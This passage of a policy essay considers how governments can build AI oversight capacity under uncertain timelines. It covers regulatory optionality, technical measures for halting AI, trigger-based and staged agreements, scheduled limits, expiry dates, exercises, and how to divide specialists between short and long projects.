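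In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, make a more general case for preparing first and deciding later. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later.

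The proposal is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would be worth more than the money. They recommend reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, better security at AI companies, and a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Most of these measures would hardly burden developers. They estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

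Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of these measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled, and might not be enough if dangerous AI were imminent, so their argument is strongest for timelines between those extremes. If building capacity takes years and only one year is left, a government has to manage mostly with what it already has. A government willing to waste money would still face a shortage of specialists, whose lost time it can't replace. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

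The main objection is that officials with the means to intervene will look for reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that nobody will abuse new authorities. But he expects AI companies to benefit too, since they might prefer competent, targeted rules if the public suddenly demands regulation.

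The reply about elected politicians is weaker than it looks, because the White House is one of the supervisors. The risk of abuse also grows with time. If a government has a 1% chance each year of seriously misusing a new capacity, the chance that it does so at least once is 5% over five years, 18% over twenty and 26% over thirty. People who expect AI to take decades therefore have more reason to worry about misuse than people who expect it in 2028.

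Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal. They think the US government appears to have abused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic, although they note that in a real emergency one might want a government to be able to force a company to change a model. Leaving the powers out makes sense on long timelines, but in an abrupt takeoff a government could learn through required reports that something is going wrong and lack the authority to stop it. If takeoff lasts ten weeks, the legislature would have to write and pass a law granting that authority during those weeks.

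### Being able to halt AI without halting it

The difference between having a capacity and using it is clearest in the case of a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a MIRI paper, lists 35 technical measures and, separately, five plans that would use them. The plans range from a twenty-year ban on superintelligence to a strategy in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage. Chip tracking is crucial for many of these plans, so people who disagree about whether or how to halt can still agree to start a chip register.

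Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. Fifteen of the 35, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres, face no technological hurdles. Twelve need significant work, and eight, including secure controls inside chips, have no working prototype. Most of the plans depend on some of those eight.

Some of the measures restrict people as soon as they are in place. Tracking where leading AI researchers are and whom they work for needs no new technology, but it intrudes on them even if AI development is never halted. Limiting the open release of models also restricts people from the first day. A useful check is whether anyone would have to stop doing something on the day the measure is ready. Nobody would for a chip register or a rehearsed shutdown procedure, so a government can build these without having decided to use them.

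The ability to halt AI can also lose its value if governments wait too long to use it. Barnett and colleagues think it is relatively simple to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. A government that develops this ability therefore needs to decide in advance how it will recognise when to use it.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

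Governments can write an agreement in advance that takes effect only if a trigger is met. After the oil embargo of 1973, a group of oil-importing countries agreed to build up reserves, and to cut consumption and share oil if their supplies fell by 7%. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, the shortfall was only around 4%, so the sharing system stayed inactive while the price of oil more than doubled. The trigger measured the shortfall, but much of the damage came from panic about the price.

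The members later added a looser procedure with no fixed percentage. On 11 January 1991, with war in the Gulf about to start, they agreed on a plan to make an extra 2.5 million barrels a day available. They activated it on 17 January, within a day of the first air strikes.

The United States and China could similarly draft the terms of a short joint pause now. IFP recommends that the testing centre write "if-then" guidelines for rapid capability growth. One possible threshold it suggests is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. IFP thinks the planning would be more valuable than following the guidelines exactly.

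A trigger shortens response time because the drafting is already done. It is weaker on long timelines because a threshold designed for the dangers of 2026 may miss those of 2040. The experience with oil suggests letting either a measurement or a joint decision by the leaders activate an agreement, so that the leaders can act when the measurement misses a danger.

### Stages that each work alone

Another way to prepare for an unknown date is to divide an agreement into stages, each useful even if the next never comes. In Helsinki in 1975, 35 countries from both sides of the Cold War agreed to give three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice and gave one another the right to inspect. The next year, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

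The notices had some value from the start, which is what a government needs if AI may arrive before the talks end. But inspections took another eleven years. An easy first stage can reduce the pressure to agree on a harder one, and in an abrupt takeoff countries would be stuck at whatever stage they had reached. Negotiators could limit this problem by drafting the later stages at the beginning, so leaders can skip ahead in an emergency. *The Scramble* goes through its stages in months rather than years for the same reason.

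### Limits that change on a schedule

A compute limit that nobody updates soon becomes useless. One remedy is to write the updates into the agreement. Under a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, most rich countries have to cut their use of certain refrigerants by 10% from 2019, 40% from 2024 and 85% from 2036, with no further negotiation. The US Clean Air Act is weaker because it schedules a review of air quality standards every five years, but no changes to them. The limit on lead in the air, set in 1978, stayed the same until 2008, when the government cut it by 90%.

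Anyone setting a schedule for AI would have to guess the rate of progress. Suppose a compute limit automatically falls tenfold every year, to match Ho's best guess of how fast algorithms improve. If the true rate is 2× a year, after three years the limit will be 125 times stricter than intended. If it is 50×, the limit will be 125 times too loose. Both rates are within Ho's 80% interval.

Somebody therefore has to be able to correct the schedule. Winter and Bullock would rather leave such definitions to a regulator than write them into law. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A regulator could have changed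 the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature, though regulators are less accountable to voters.

Scheduled cuts solve the problem of ageing mainly on long timelines. They do little in a ten-week takeoff, which could begin and end between two annual updates. Officials may also put off an urgent change because the next update is already scheduled. An agreement could avoid both problems by requiring an extra review whenever capability grows faster than the schedule was designed for.

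### Expiry dates

An expiry date stops a bad rule from lasting forever, which makes it easier for governments to accept a rule they are unsure about. But nobody can ensure that the date falls at a convenient time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire 16 days after President Biden took office in 2021. The two governments extended it two days before the deadline. It allowed only one extension and ended in February 2026 without a successor. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, the day before a government shutdown began, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

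Shorter agreements make such accidents more likely. Suppose that renewing an AI agreement takes six months of talks, and that a ten-week takeoff could start at any time. The chance that the takeoff overlaps with the talks is about 14% if the agreement lasts five years and 35% if it lasts two.

Governments can reduce the danger by choosing what happens if they fail to decide in time. A hotline or a chip register should continue by default, because losing it during a crisis would do more harm than keeping it a few months too long. Emergency powers should lapse by default, because the people who hold them may want to keep them.

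### Regular exercises

Governments wrote conventions on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, and they also practise using them. The IAEA holds its largest exercise every three to five years. The June 2025 exercise simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear power plant and lasted about a day and a half. Exercises shorten response time and, on long timelines, maintain skills that nobody has needed for years.

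Exercises also take time from people who are still building the measure, which matters most when little time is left. A rival may also mistake an exercise for the real thing. In November 1983, some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, although historians disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were. An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on its lessons. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 but had completed fewer than half of the resulting 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

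For AI, a short exercise in the next few months would be more useful than an elaborate one in three years. It could show in an afternoon that officials don't know whom to call at a data centre, a problem that is quick to fix.

### How should ten specialists divide their time?

Suppose a government has ten specialists. It could assign some to work that would be usable within a year, such as defining incidents, writing inspection procedures and drafting the terms of a pause, and the others to projects that need five years, such as tamper-proof hardware and a data centre that both sides trust.

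The expected-value model can suggest a split if each doubling of a team adds the same amount of value, which is the assumption of diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt used. The best ratio is then

people on one-year work ÷ people on five-year work = (*p*₁ × *b*₁) ÷ (*p*₅ × *b*₅)

where *p* is the chance that the work is finished before AI arrives and *b* is the good that doubling the team would do if it is. The table rounds the results to whole people, with those on one-year work first.

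| Chance that AI arrives within one year, and within five | *b*₅ is twice *b*₁ | *b*₅ is five times *b*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 20% (close to Ord's view) | 4 and 6 | 2 and 8 |
| 10% and 47% | 5 and 5 | 3 and 7 |
| 20% and 80% | 7 and 3 | 4 and 6 |
| 50% and 95% | 8 and 2 | 7 and 3 |

The forecasts differ greatly, but in each column the split changes by only four or five people. Changing the benefit of the slow work affects the split nearly as much as changing the forecast does. The formula always assigns somebody to each kind of work, which is sensible for governments in general but can mislead a small one. Two people may be too few to design secure hardware, so a government that can spare only two should probably lend them to an ally's project.

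If five people do the one-year work and five do the five-year work, two in the one-year group could write procedures for inspecting data centres and counting chips. One could define incidents for the US–China channel, one could draft the terms of a pause, and one could run exercises. In the five-year group, three could design an add-on processor and try to break it, and two could plan the shared data centre with foreign engineers.

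This split should be temporary, because the one-year work will be mostly done by the end of 2027. If AI hasn't arrived by then, one or two people can keep the procedures up to date while the rest move to the slower projects. The government should therefore hire engineers where it can, because they can help count chips in an emergency and, unlike treaty lawyers, can also design secure processors.

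New evidence should also change the split. The government should move people to one-year work if outside evaluators with access to AI companies report that progress is still speeding up, if AI agents begin to choose research directions well without human help, or if a president suddenly wants a deal. It should move people to the slow work if the acceleration fades for a year or if a prototype survives serious attempts to break it, since that work is then more likely to succeed.

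The government should not move staff in response to every new forecast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the time left fell by about half in under three months this year, and a five-year project that loses staff after each such revision will never be finished. The government could review the staffing split every six months and change it only if the evidence justifies moving at least two people. If evaluators report a sharp acceleration between reviews, it should hold the next review immediately.
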